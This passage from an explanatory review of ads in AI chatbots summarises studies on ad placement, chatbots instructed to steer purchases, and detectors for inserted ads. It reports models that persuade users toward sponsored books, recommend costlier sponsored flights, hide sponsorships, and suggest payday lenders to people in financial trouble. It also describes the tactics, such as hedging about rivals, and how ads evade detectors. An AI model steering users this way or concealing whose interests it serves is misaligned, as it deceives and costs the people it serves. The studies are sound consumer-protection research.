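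The same pattern appears when the ads are labeled. Raters then liked the four positions in exactly the reverse order of how visible the ads were, although the late ad and the one after the answer were about equally hard to notice. With or without labels, raters preferred the version with the more visible ad only about a third of the time. People may like ads that bother them less, or a late ad may fit the surrounding text better and so seem more relevant. The data can't separate these explanations.

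Raters also seem to have made little distinction between trusting a version and liking it. When they expressed a view on both, they preferred the version they found more trustworthy in 97% of unlabelled comparisons and 94% of labelled ones. The trust scores probably reflect how acceptable the ad felt more than any judgment about manipulation.

The raters also differed from ordinary users because they knew that both versions contained an ad. As an attention check, they had to say which version placed it earlier and submit its text. The visibility scores therefore show where an ad stands out to someone who is looking for it. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study weren't looking for ads, so we should expect them to miss more.

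Nobody compared a labelled version with an unlabelled one, or either with an ad-free answer. The scores only rank positions within each condition, so people didn't necessarily trust a labelled ad after the answer (0.432) more than an unlabelled ad that scored 0.374. Labels could lower trust in every position without changing these scores.

The ads' wording also varied with position, because an LLM reworded each ad to fit the sentences around it. The early and late positions were the two gaps in the answer where a similarity measure predicted the least disruption, so an ad placed less carefully in the middle of an answer would presumably do worse.

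The raters were students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China. Ai and colleagues report 12 raters in one place, but 32 and 30 for the two conditions in another. The totals imply that the study kept one judgment per question for each pair, so we can't tell how often two people would disagree about the same ad. But the average ranking is stable, since the two halves gave nearly the same scores when Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the conversations in half at random.

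LLMs were poor substitutes for these raters. Eight leading models answered the same questions, and on average 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. Most of the models strongly favoured putting the ad after the answer, whether or not the ad was labelled. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave that position 0.688 for overall preference without a label, compared with 0.281 from people. Studies that use an LLM to predict readers' reactions to ads may therefore miss the appeal of an unlabelled ad inside the answer.

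The click scores suggest where a provider might place ads, though they measure stated intentions, since raters said which ad they would be more likely to click if they had to click one. When ads were labelled, the position after the answer came first for both clicks and overall preference, which gives a provider little reason to put a labelled ad anywhere else. Without a label, that position still came first for clicks, but readers preferred the late position inside the answer. A provider that doesn't label its ads and wants to keep its users happy therefore has a reason to put them inside the answer.

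### Ads inside the answer and ads around it

The format in *LLMAdBench* most like an adjacent ad is a labelled line after the answer, but that line is a short piece of text in the same column, without the logo, picture and border of a card. None of the ads changed the rest of the answer, so *LLMAdBench* doesn't measure how people judge steering.

*Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) reports two online experiments that varied whether a chatbot showed ads, whether the ads were text or images, and whether they appeared at the top, at the bottom, in a sidebar or as native ads in the conversation. Adding ads did not reduce users' satisfaction or trust.

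This seems to contradict the 22 people who told Tang and colleagues that ads had reduced their trust. The difference may lie in the method, because many of those complaints came after the survey had drawn attention to the ads. The presence of ads alone didn't lower average ratings in that study either. Users can rate an assistant highly even though they would object if they knew more, so a provider that monitors only satisfaction could miss the problem.

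Among text ads, those at the top worked best because they caught people's attention first. Image ads in the sidebar did little for brand recognition, probably because users were following the conversation down the page, much as people ignore banners on websites. Adjacent ads therefore vary a good deal in effectiveness. A study that compared embedded ads only with sidebar ads would make embedding look more powerful than one that compared them with text ads at the top.

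The native ads left what Zhuang and colleagues call implicit brand memory, despite low explicit recognition. Implicit memory of something affects a person's later responses even if they don't remember encountering it. "Recognition" here usually means remembering the brand rather than realising that its mention was an ad, but the result still matters for discounting. A beginner who later finds the name Merrow familiar, without remembering that it came from a chatbot's answer, has no reason to ask whether somebody paid for the mention.

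## Experiments that measure what people choose

People can rate a chatbot highly and still ignore the products it promotes. To test whether ads change decisions, researchers have to let people choose something and compare those who saw the promotion with those who didn't. A few research groups have run such experiments with chatbots, mostly with books as the products.

### Two novels by the same author

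In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) gave 528 people in the UK ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant. The assistant told them about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and they then said which one they would buy. The books had similar prices and ratings, so few people were likely to have a strong preference at the start. The assistant had instructions to favour one book in half the conversations and the other in the rest, by stressing the favoured book's strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying.

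Reversing the assistant's instructions changed the share of people who chose a given book by 36 percentage points. Werner and colleagues describe this as 36% of people switching their choice. But no one in the experiment used a neutral assistant, so the figure combines the effects of steering people in opposite directions. If both effects were equally strong, each led about 18 people in 100 to choose a different book than they would have after neutral advice. The purchase was also hypothetical.

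In one conversation, for example, a participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels most. The assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, and it admitted that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was closer to fantasy. It then asked whether the participant enjoyed trying new genres. When they said yes, it told them that their "adventurous spirit" made *Norwegian Wood* especially suitable. Without saying anything false, the assistant had used the participant's preference for fantasy, which was a reason to buy *Kafka on the Shore*, to argue for *Norwegian Wood*.

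About 61% of participants realised that the assistant was trying to influence them, and nearly all of those correctly named the book it was promoting. The steering still shifted their choices, though perhaps less than it shifted everyone else's. The 61% is probably higher than it would be among ordinary users, because the instructions had explained that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and participants could win £2 for correctly answering the questions about steering. The experiment also had no unsteered group, so we can't tell how many people would have suspected an assistant that wasn't trying to influence them.

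### A fifth of the catalogue

The eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues gave people many more options and a real reward. The participants, all American eBook readers, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40 and picked one to receive. (The researchers later found that they couldn't send the eBooks and paid people the price instead, but everyone had chosen in the belief that a book was coming.)

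Some participants used an ordinary search engine that showed ten books a page. On each page, the system picked two books at random, treated them as sponsored and moved them to the top. The others talked to a chatbot that fetched five books at a time, one of which was randomly chosen as sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Sponsoring books at random provides the missing baseline. Whichever book a person would have chosen without promotion, it had a one-in-five chance of being sponsored. If promotion had no effect, 20% of people would therefore choose a sponsored book, and anything above that is influence in Qiu and Mei's sense.

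| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Points above 20% | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top of the results, no label | 22.4% | 2.4 | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First in the chatbot's suggestions, neutral descriptions, no label | 26.8% | 6.8 | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | As above, but the model had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 41.2 | 17.9% |
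| Persuasion with warning and label | As in chat persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.5 | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade without letting it show | 40.7% | 20.7 | 9.5% |

Without promotion, about 80 people in 100 would have picked an unsponsored book. In the chat persuasion condition, 39 did, so the chatbot redirected about half of those 80 to sponsored books.

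All five models could do this. When the models were told only to persuade, the share of people choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. But each figure is based on only about 80 people, and the differences between models were not statistically reliable.

### Where the 38.8 points came from

A chatbot instructed to persuade beat search placement by 38.8 points. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot without that instruction accounted for 4.4 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant (plausible range −4 to 13). The other 34.4 points came from the instruction to persuade, since the screen was the same in both chat conditions.

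In the chat placement condition, the sponsored books appeared unmarked among the assistant's own suggestions, and the effect was small. Placement inside the assistant's recommendations seems to have little effect on its own. Most of the influence came from the model arguing for the product. A single inserted sentence about Merrow's returns policy may therefore have an effect closer to 7 points than to 41, although even one sentence of sales copy has more effect than a neutral description.

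The 4.4 points are a less exact measure of what conversation adds, because the two interfaces differed in other ways. The search engine promoted two books in ten and the chatbot one in five, and people saw more books at once in the search results. A place at the top of the search results also had surprisingly little effect. In Lewandowski's recipe task, most people chose the first result when it had no label, but people presumably browse further when choosing a novel than when looking for a recipe.

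### Why detection was lowest where influence was weakest

The detection figures are easy to misread. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone who said no scored zero.

| Condition | Reported bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
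|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The last column is roughly the product of the two before it. It is tiny in the search condition because there was hardly anything to detect. The descriptions were neutral, and the only clue was the order of the results. A participant who said that the search engine had not steered them scored zero, but was nearly right, since the influence was only 2.4 points. The few who reported bias named sponsored books only slightly more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

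Their suspicions are still useful because they show how often people complain of bias with almost no evidence of it, which was in about 11% of cases. A chatbot that openly pushed sponsored books only doubled that figure. One that concealed its persuasion raised it by 3 points over the search engine, which could be chance, yet still moved about 21 people in 100 to a sponsored book. The 9.5% is therefore more worrying than the 2.9%, even though it is higher.

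People who became suspicious of a persuasive chatbot were usually right about which books it favoured, but many did not become suspicious. Heavy promotion makes some people suspicious but persuades many more. Similarly, a prominent brand in the cereal game made the advertising easier to recognise but did not protect the children who played it.

### What the label did

With the warning and the "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 4.

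Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the chatbot's promotion of them was no evidence of quality, and a group that ignored it completely would have chosen sponsored books 20% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the label removed 5.7 of the 41.2 points of influence, or about a seventh. Even a fall of 15 points would have left well over half of the influence in place. The label's effect was not statistically significant, so it may have helped moderately or not at all, but the experiment rules out that it neutralised the persuasion.

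Only 39.9% of the people who received the warning and saw the labels reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants took "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot described the options. Some may also have thought that promotion isn't bias if the system declares it, so the 35.1% should not be read as the share of people who noticed the label.

The yellow label in Lewandowski's search experiment worked better, cutting choices of the top result by about 21 points. A search result has a line or two of text, while a chatbot can surround its label with reasons to ignore it, and its doubts about the other books carry no label. Either difference might explain why the chatbot's label had a weaker effect, but Salvi and colleagues never labelled neutrally described books, so we don't know how the label would have performed without the persuasion.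 The labelled and unlabelled groups also came from separate studies, run in February and January 2026, but this probably matters little because both used the same recruitment method.

People in Werner and colleagues' experiment also knew from the start whose interests the assistant served, and it still influenced their choices. Everyone received the same explanation, so the experiment can't show how much stronger its influence would have been without one.

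### Running down the rivals

To see how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues defined six strategies for promoting a book and five for discouraging readers from choosing one. Three LLMs checked every description for each strategy, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. The researchers then tested which strategies were associated with choosing a sponsored book, controlling for the others.

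The model's doubts about unsponsored books were the best predictor of a sponsored choice. A conversation in which it hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one in which it treated both alike. Perfunctory descriptions of the unsponsored books were associated with an increase of about 19 points, and claims that a sponsored book suited the particular reader with an increase of about 12. Superlatives did not predict choices, but nearly every sponsored book received them, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

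These are only correlations, because the models adapted their tactics to each customer. A hesitant customer may have prompted more warnings and also been easier to sway. An experiment that instructed some models not to criticise rivals would show whether the criticism itself affects what customers choose.

Concealment made the chatbots less effective. They treated the rival books more equally and dropped about half of the extra personalisation, and sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points. The change in strategies accounts statistically for 11.8 of those points. A provider that wants to avoid suspicion may therefore have to accept fewer sales, but users can hardly rely on that for protection.

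Outright false praise was rare and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others, so a rule against false claims would have applied to very little of this steering.

An advertiser can't use the most effective of these tactics unnoticed on a card below an independent answer. Merrow could criticise the Larch One on its card, but readers would see that the criticism came from Merrow.

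### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it. (In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money.) Salvi and colleagues had expected chatbots to increase the share who kept their book, but the differences between conditions were not significant. They argue that people would readily have given up their books if the chatbots had merely pressured them into choosing, so the persuasion must have created real conviction.

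The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same swap. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, 3.2 points with chat placement and 1.2 points in the search condition. The drop in the search condition could be due to chance. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

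The five-point change looks small partly because most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the chat persuasion condition, 152 of 404 people had kept their book. After learning about the sponsorship, 26 of those 152 (about one in six) asked for the money instead, while 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. In the search condition, 10 of 133 (about one in thirteen) gave up their book.

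Most people stood by their choice, but a noticeable minority valued the book less once they knew why the chatbot had recommended it. Some may simply have felt they should change their answer, because a researcher had just told them about the manipulation and then asked the question again.

### Whether people who kept their book lost anything

Someone who keeps a book may still have been harmed, because the swap only tests whether the book is worth more than a dollar to them. Suppose a reader would have valued their own choice at $5 and values the sponsored book at $3. They would keep either one, so the test does not detect that the steering left them $2 worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the general point that a person's choice of a product does not measure how much they benefit from it.

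Another problem is that participants decided whether to keep the book before reading any of it. What they knew about it came largely from the chatbot, so a reader it had completely misled would have been the most eager to keep the book. Asking the same people a month later whether they had finished it would have been more informative.

Participants in this experiment probably lost little by choosing a sponsored book. The chatbot's search tool had matched all five books in each set to the request, the sponsored one was as likely as any other to be good, and participants in every condition were about equally confident that their book suited them. More than 60% preferred a dollar to the book anyway. A beginner deciding between the $90 Larch and the $150 Glide has more to lose but also more reason to check reviews, which Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to do. The study covers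 a single shopping session with one cheap kind of product, and people may become more trusting or more wary over months of using an assistant.

To measure harm directly, researchers need to know what people want before anyone tries to persuade them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, recorded participants' preferences before they chose with the help of recommendation algorithms. When the algorithm served only the user's interests, people picked options that were worth more by those earlier preferences. The same method could measure how much value people lose when they use a sponsored chatbot.

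Another approach is to include an option that nobody has a good reason to choose. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to pick one of two virtual index funds, one of which was the better choice whatever the investor's tastes. A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. This is the strongest evidence that a persuasive chatbot can leave people worse off, because differences in taste cannot explain the result. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively.

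Unsponsored recommendations can also cost people money. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal tested how such recommendations from chatbots affect real purchases in a laboratory. The chatbots directed shoppers to established brands at higher prices without a clear gain in quality, according to a summary in the online publication ProMarket. A sponsor that paid to promote a cheap, little-known shoe could in principle leave the buyer better off than independent advice would.

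### The comparison nobody has published

No published randomised experiment appears to have compared what people choose when a labelled ad sits beside an independent answer with what they choose when an ad is embedded in the answer. Salvi and colleagues come closest, but they did not label the ads in either of their two placement conditions, and they tested the label only on a chatbot that was also persuading users.

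The user studies don't fill this gap. Tang and colleagues did not test adjacent ads, and neither Ai and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues report which products people chose.

For now, we have to work from indirect evidence. Chat placement, which made sponsored books prominent without arguing for them, produced 6.8 points of influence. A labelled card could have less influence, because many users will skip it and some of the rest will discount it, or more, because it has a picture and a slogan, and LLMs can write good slogans. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred AI-written ads to human-written ones by 59% to 41%. But the card seems very unlikely to match the chat persuasion condition, because it would have to redirect half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else, while the answer directly above it went on giving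 them independent advice.

The difference between the effects of the card and a plain inserted sentence is much harder to predict, because both effects may be small. A good experiment would give six groups the same question and product. One group would see only the baseline answer, and another would see it with a labelled card. Two groups would see the card's exact words inserted into the answer, one with a label and one without. The last two would see a steered answer, again with and without a label.

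Salvi and colleagues had about 400 people in each condition, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference would take larger groups. If 25% of people chose the product after seeing a card and 30% chose it after reading an inserted sentence, detecting the difference would take about 1,250 people in each group by the usual formula. Six groups of that size, at the $2 that Salvi and colleagues paid each participant, would cost about $15,000 plus the price of whatever people chose.

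## Tests of whether models favour sponsors and whether steering can be caught

The chatbots that talked people into choosing sponsored books had instructions to persuade. A provider could give a much milder instruction, such as telling the model that some companies are partners and deserve some preference. Researchers have tested how models respond to such instructions, and whether software or a warning can protect users from the effects.

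### A mild preference for some airlines

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned extra commission from a few airlines. Its instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results.

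Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate varied widely between models, as the first column of figures shows for five of the newest.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Hid the sponsorship when it did | Suggested a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
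| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

(Ranges cover different customers and reasoning settings. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the paper's text gives lower figures in the second column, 28% and 50%.)

The other columns cover further conflicts of interest. In one, the customer had already chosen an airline and asked to book with it. Every model sometimes interrupted with a sponsored alternative. Averaged across models, 65% of these interruptions did not disclose the sponsorship and 21% left out the price, although the models that hid prices were mostly older or weaker. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but some models described the sponsored flight more warmly than the one the customer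 wanted. Grok 4.1 Fast did this about 96% of the time.

In another test, a student asked for help with a maths problem while the model had instructions to promote paid study services where they would benefit the user. All the models solved the problem, which made a paid service unnecessary. Grok 4.1 Fast still recommended one in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. In the most serious test, the customer was in financial trouble and the sponsor sold payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Only Claude 4.5 Opus almost always left the lender out of its answers.

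Claude's results show that favouring a sponsor and hiding the sponsorship are separate problems. Claude was the least likely of the five to recommend the more expensive flight, and it almost never described the sponsored option as better. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never told the customer that the flight was sponsored. A provider that tests a model only for biased recommendations would miss this lack of disclosure.

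Larger models protected the customer more than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but less in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Newer versions have since replaced the most recent commercial models in the test (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus), so the ranking is a poor guide to which current assistant is safest.

### Are the models just following instructions?

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objected to the study. It argued that the researchers had told the models to treat some airlines as sponsored, so the result shows that models follow instructions, not whether ChatGPT or Gemini steers real customers.

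The test shows how a model behaves once it has information about sponsors. If OpenAI keeps its ads away from the chat model, as it says it does, the model has no sponsor to favour, so this danger applies to ads embedded in the answer, not to a card below it.

The first half is less convincing, because the same mild instruction produced rates from 28% to 83%, so the models must have differed in how they weighed it against the customer's interests. Even when Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini a much clearer instruction to serve only the customer, the two models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Most other models recommended it less often under that instruction, though many still did so at rates well above zero. A company therefore can't assume that telling a model to put users first will work.

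### A second team repeats the tests

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten models that anyone can download and two of the original models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment. The ten downloadable models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026.

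Maier and colleagues conclude that the central claims hold up. All twelve models did favour the sponsor in a good share of trials, but only three did so more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original. Two further results differ from the first study:

- GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, when the original figures implied about 71% by the second team's reading. The team suspects that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.
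- GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up a sponsored flight unasked in 11% of trials. The original range was 73% to 86%.

The closest match between the two studies may not be a match. Both teams fitted a statistical model to GPT-3.5's choices and estimated its basic tendency to favour the sponsor, at 0.86 in the first study, by Wu and colleagues, and 0.81 in the second, by Maier and colleagues. Maier and colleagues read both numbers as log-odds, which convert to probabilities of 70% and 69%. But Wu and colleagues call their estimates of this tendency rates, and all the values they published for it lie between 0 and 1. If 0.86 means 86%, the second study's 69% is 17 points lower.

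The rerun also showed how much these percentages depend on details of the method. An LLM judge classifies each reply by the flight it recommends. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave the judge too little room to finish its reasoning, and the measured share of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when they had expected about 65%. Another mistake let the judge see the model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsor". The judge counted this as disclosure to the customer, so the measured rate of hidden sponsorship fell to 3%.

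Even with these errors fixed, the ten models' average for the same replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three judges scored them. The judges disagreed even more about whether a reply hid the sponsorship. We should therefore trust large differences between models more than any single percentage.

Results were most consistent for payday loans. The ten downloadable models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include replies that named a lender to warn against it. After reading 30 replies, the researchers estimated that such cases made up less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to rule out a rate of nearly 10%.

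### Customers who seem rich

Wu and colleagues gave the models clues about the customer's status, such as an occupation. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of high-status customers and 48.6% of low-status ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. All ten downloadable models in the rerun also recommended the more expensive flight more often to high-status customers, although the gap was statistically reliable for only three.

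To separate the customer's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues gave some models exact figures for wealth and commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − dear fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × dear fare

Here α is the model's tendency to favour the sponsor regardless of the figures, while β and γ are the weights it gives to the customer's cost and the company's earnings. An extra $700 is 14% of a customer's wealth if they have $5,000 but only 0.35% if they have $200,000, so a model with a high β protects poorer customers more. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.

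Maier and colleagues' grid for GPT-3.5 Turbo makes this easy to see.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The size of the commission made almost no difference. A sponsor apparently didn't need to offer the company much, because the instruction to favour it was enough on its own.

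The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so the customer was paying double because of a partnership, not for a better airline. This counts against the innocent explanation that View from the Wing suggests for the gap, that a wealthy traveller may happily pay more for a better airline. Overpaying does harm a rich customer less, but a "Sponsored" label would not reveal that an assistant had guessed a user's income from their job and used that guess to decide how hard to push.

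### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could avoid being steered. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| The customer also asks the model to | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing extra) | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
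| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Choose the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o's rate fell from 45% to 26% when the company instructed it to serve only the customer, and to zero when the customer asked for a table.

A table might help because what an LLM has already written influences what it writes next. Once the table lists both fares, any recommendation of the more expensive flight has to follow a row showing its higher fare. A table also gives every product the same columns, which leaves less room for the warm descriptions of sponsored books and perfunctory descriptions of their rivals that Salvi and colleagues observed. If our beginner asked for a table of running shoes, the steered answer could hardly keep omitting the Merrow Glide's $150 price.

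But the request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone removed nearly all of the effect. Adding the table reduced the effect by a further 1.4 percentage points for the downloadable models and 6.5 for the OpenAI ones. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the table caused most of the reduction.

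The rule works well for flights because the customer knows what they want. A beginner who doesn't know what makes a good running shoe can't give the assistant a simple test, and the cheapest shoe may hurt. The customer's message in this experiment also listed both flights, so the model couldn't leave one out without the customer noticing. An assistant that searches for products itself decides which ones appear in the table, and it can fill a column such as "best for beginners" with opinions. Maier and colleagues add that comparison does little for people in financial distress, who can't shop around.

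### When an agent does the shopping

Some assistants now search for products or buy them on the user's behalf. An ad then has to influence the software before it reaches a person, and its placement may matter less. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents inspect more listings than human shoppers do. Agents also look at lower-ranked listings less often, but rank affects them less than it affects people, and they are most likely to skip the middle of the list. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly when they were set to reason less. Wadi and Ma suggest that the product details shown may matter more than the position a seller pays for.

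*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording all shift what AI agents choose, citing experiments that include *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). An agent that rated labelled products lower would be treating ads sceptically on its user's behalf, more consistently than most people do, but it would also give sellers a reason to leave the label off.

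Pouryousef and colleagues examined tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. They found evidence of ads on only 0.57% of about 101,000 open connections. But of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave no sign that they were ads. Most of those that the researchers could trace to the tool's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on a sale. A tool may attach such a link to a result it would have returned anyway, so a missing label doesn't prove that money changed the recommendation.

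This route also blurs the difference between embedded and adjacent ads. The tool may return a separate, labelled ad, but the model then writes the answer and may keep or drop the label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard set of fields for each ad, including the advertiser's name and the reason the ad was selected. The app could show these fields to the user regardless of what the model writes.

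### How software finds an inserted ad

Ordinary ad blockers mostly recognise an ad by the web address it comes from. That can work for a banner or a card, but not for a sentence in an answer, where a blocker has to analyse the wording instead. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the leading blocklist matched only 4.5% even of the ads that reached agents as links.

Schmidt and colleagues made the first dataset for training an ad detector. They gathered 11,303 answers from the search assistants YouChat and Microsoft Copilot and had GPT-4 insert a product ad into many of them, keeping only the results in which a single sentence had changed. They then trained small language models on pairs of neighbouring sentences, some containing the ad and others the original sentence in its place. The models learned to detect when a sentence didn't belong with its neighbour.

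Recall is the share of ads that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The better of the two trained models scored above 0.9 on both measures for eight of the ten product areas, but its precision fell to 0.88 for healthcare and 0.84 for holidays. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, found 77% of the ads in a mixed test, but fewer than half of its alarms were correct.

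Some of this success came from the way GPT-4 wrote the ads. When the product had no natural link to the answer, GPT-4 tended to begin the ad with a phrase such as "for those who", which appeared in 399 of about 6,000 ads. Nearly all the ads that went undetected were closely related to the question, such as one for a bank's digital wallet in an answer about that bank's website. Ad auctions that reward a good fit would favour ads like these.

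Three people checked 50 unsponsored passages that GPT-4 had labelled as advertising, and at least two of them also judged 26 of the passages to be advertising. The assistants had probably copied the tone of company websites they found while searching. An answer can therefore sound like an ad even when nobody has paid for it, which is one reason readers can't rely on tone. The same three people spotted 47 of 50 real inserted ads that GPT-4 had missed, so people can be good at finding ads when asked to look for them.

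### When the advertiser changes style

Advertisers can try to evade a detector by changing an ad's wording. Heineking and colleagues simulated this by training detectors on one set of ads and testing them on ads written in new styles, by newer models, or both. The table shows the share of ads that each of three detectors found.

| Ads in the test | Compares neighbouring sentences | Labels every word | Checks for telltale words |
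|---|---|---|---|
| Same style and models as in training | 93.8% | 99.8% | 91.4% |
| Same style, newer models | 87.1% | 99.8% | 72.1% |
| Covert and factual, same models | 70.9% | 99.5% | 46.1% |
| Covert and factual, newer models | 62.7% | 98.9% | 43.0% |

The first detector uses Schmidt and colleagues' method with the smaller of their two models. It missed more than a third of the hardest ads. Emotional ads were usually easier to catch than factual ones, perhaps because building a mood takes more words. The detector in the middle column reads the whole answer and classifies each word by whether it belongs to a product name, an advertiser or other ad text. It found at least 98.8% of the ads in every test.

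Even a good detector's alarms are often false if ads are rare. In the first test, where almost a third of the answers contained an ad, the sentence detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean answers and the word detector about 0.2%. If only 100 of 10,000 answers contained an ad, the sentence detector would find 94 of them but also flag about 101 clean answers, so most of its alarms would be false. The word detector would find nearly all 100 and flag about 22 clean answers.

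Removing the ad is harder than noticing it. The word detector found the exact boundaries of 82% of the product names, advertisers and stretches of ad text in the first test, but only 69% in the hardest test. A blocker that relied on it would sometimes delete good advice or leave part of the ad behind.

### Steering that leaves nothing to find

In both studies, the researchers inserted the ad into an existing answer. The rest of the answer stayed honest, and the detector could learn how the new sentence differed from it. Heineking and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to test answers that favour a sponsor throughout.

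Worse results are likely, as the steered shoe answer from the beginning illustrates. A detector might flag "hard to beat", but it can't flag the missing price. The doubt about how quickly the Larch One wears out contains no promotional language, and an honest reviewer could have written it. When a sponsor pays only for the framing, as in the earlier example about tiredness, the answer may not name a product. These answers are suspicious because of how they differ from the baseline answer, which the detector never sees.

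Someone with access to both the sponsored and unsponsored versions of the assistant can find such steering by comparing many answers, as Qiu and Mei propose. Stronger steering takes fewer answers to detect. If the Glide comes first in 20% of unsponsored answers and 65% of sponsored ones, about 15 answers from each version are usually enough. If sponsorship raises the figure only to 25%, the tester needs about 1,100 from each.

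### Warning the user during the conversation

A detector helps only if people act on its warnings. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. They tested it on 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 turns contained scripted manipulation. Some of it was commercial, such as describing one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence. The rest included flattery and claims to have human memories.

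Participants could click a flag on any message they found manipulative. 80% flagged none of the manipulative turns, and no version of the tool significantly changed that share, though some versions seemed to change what people chose.

| Version (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No dog | 71.7% |
| Lesson about manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
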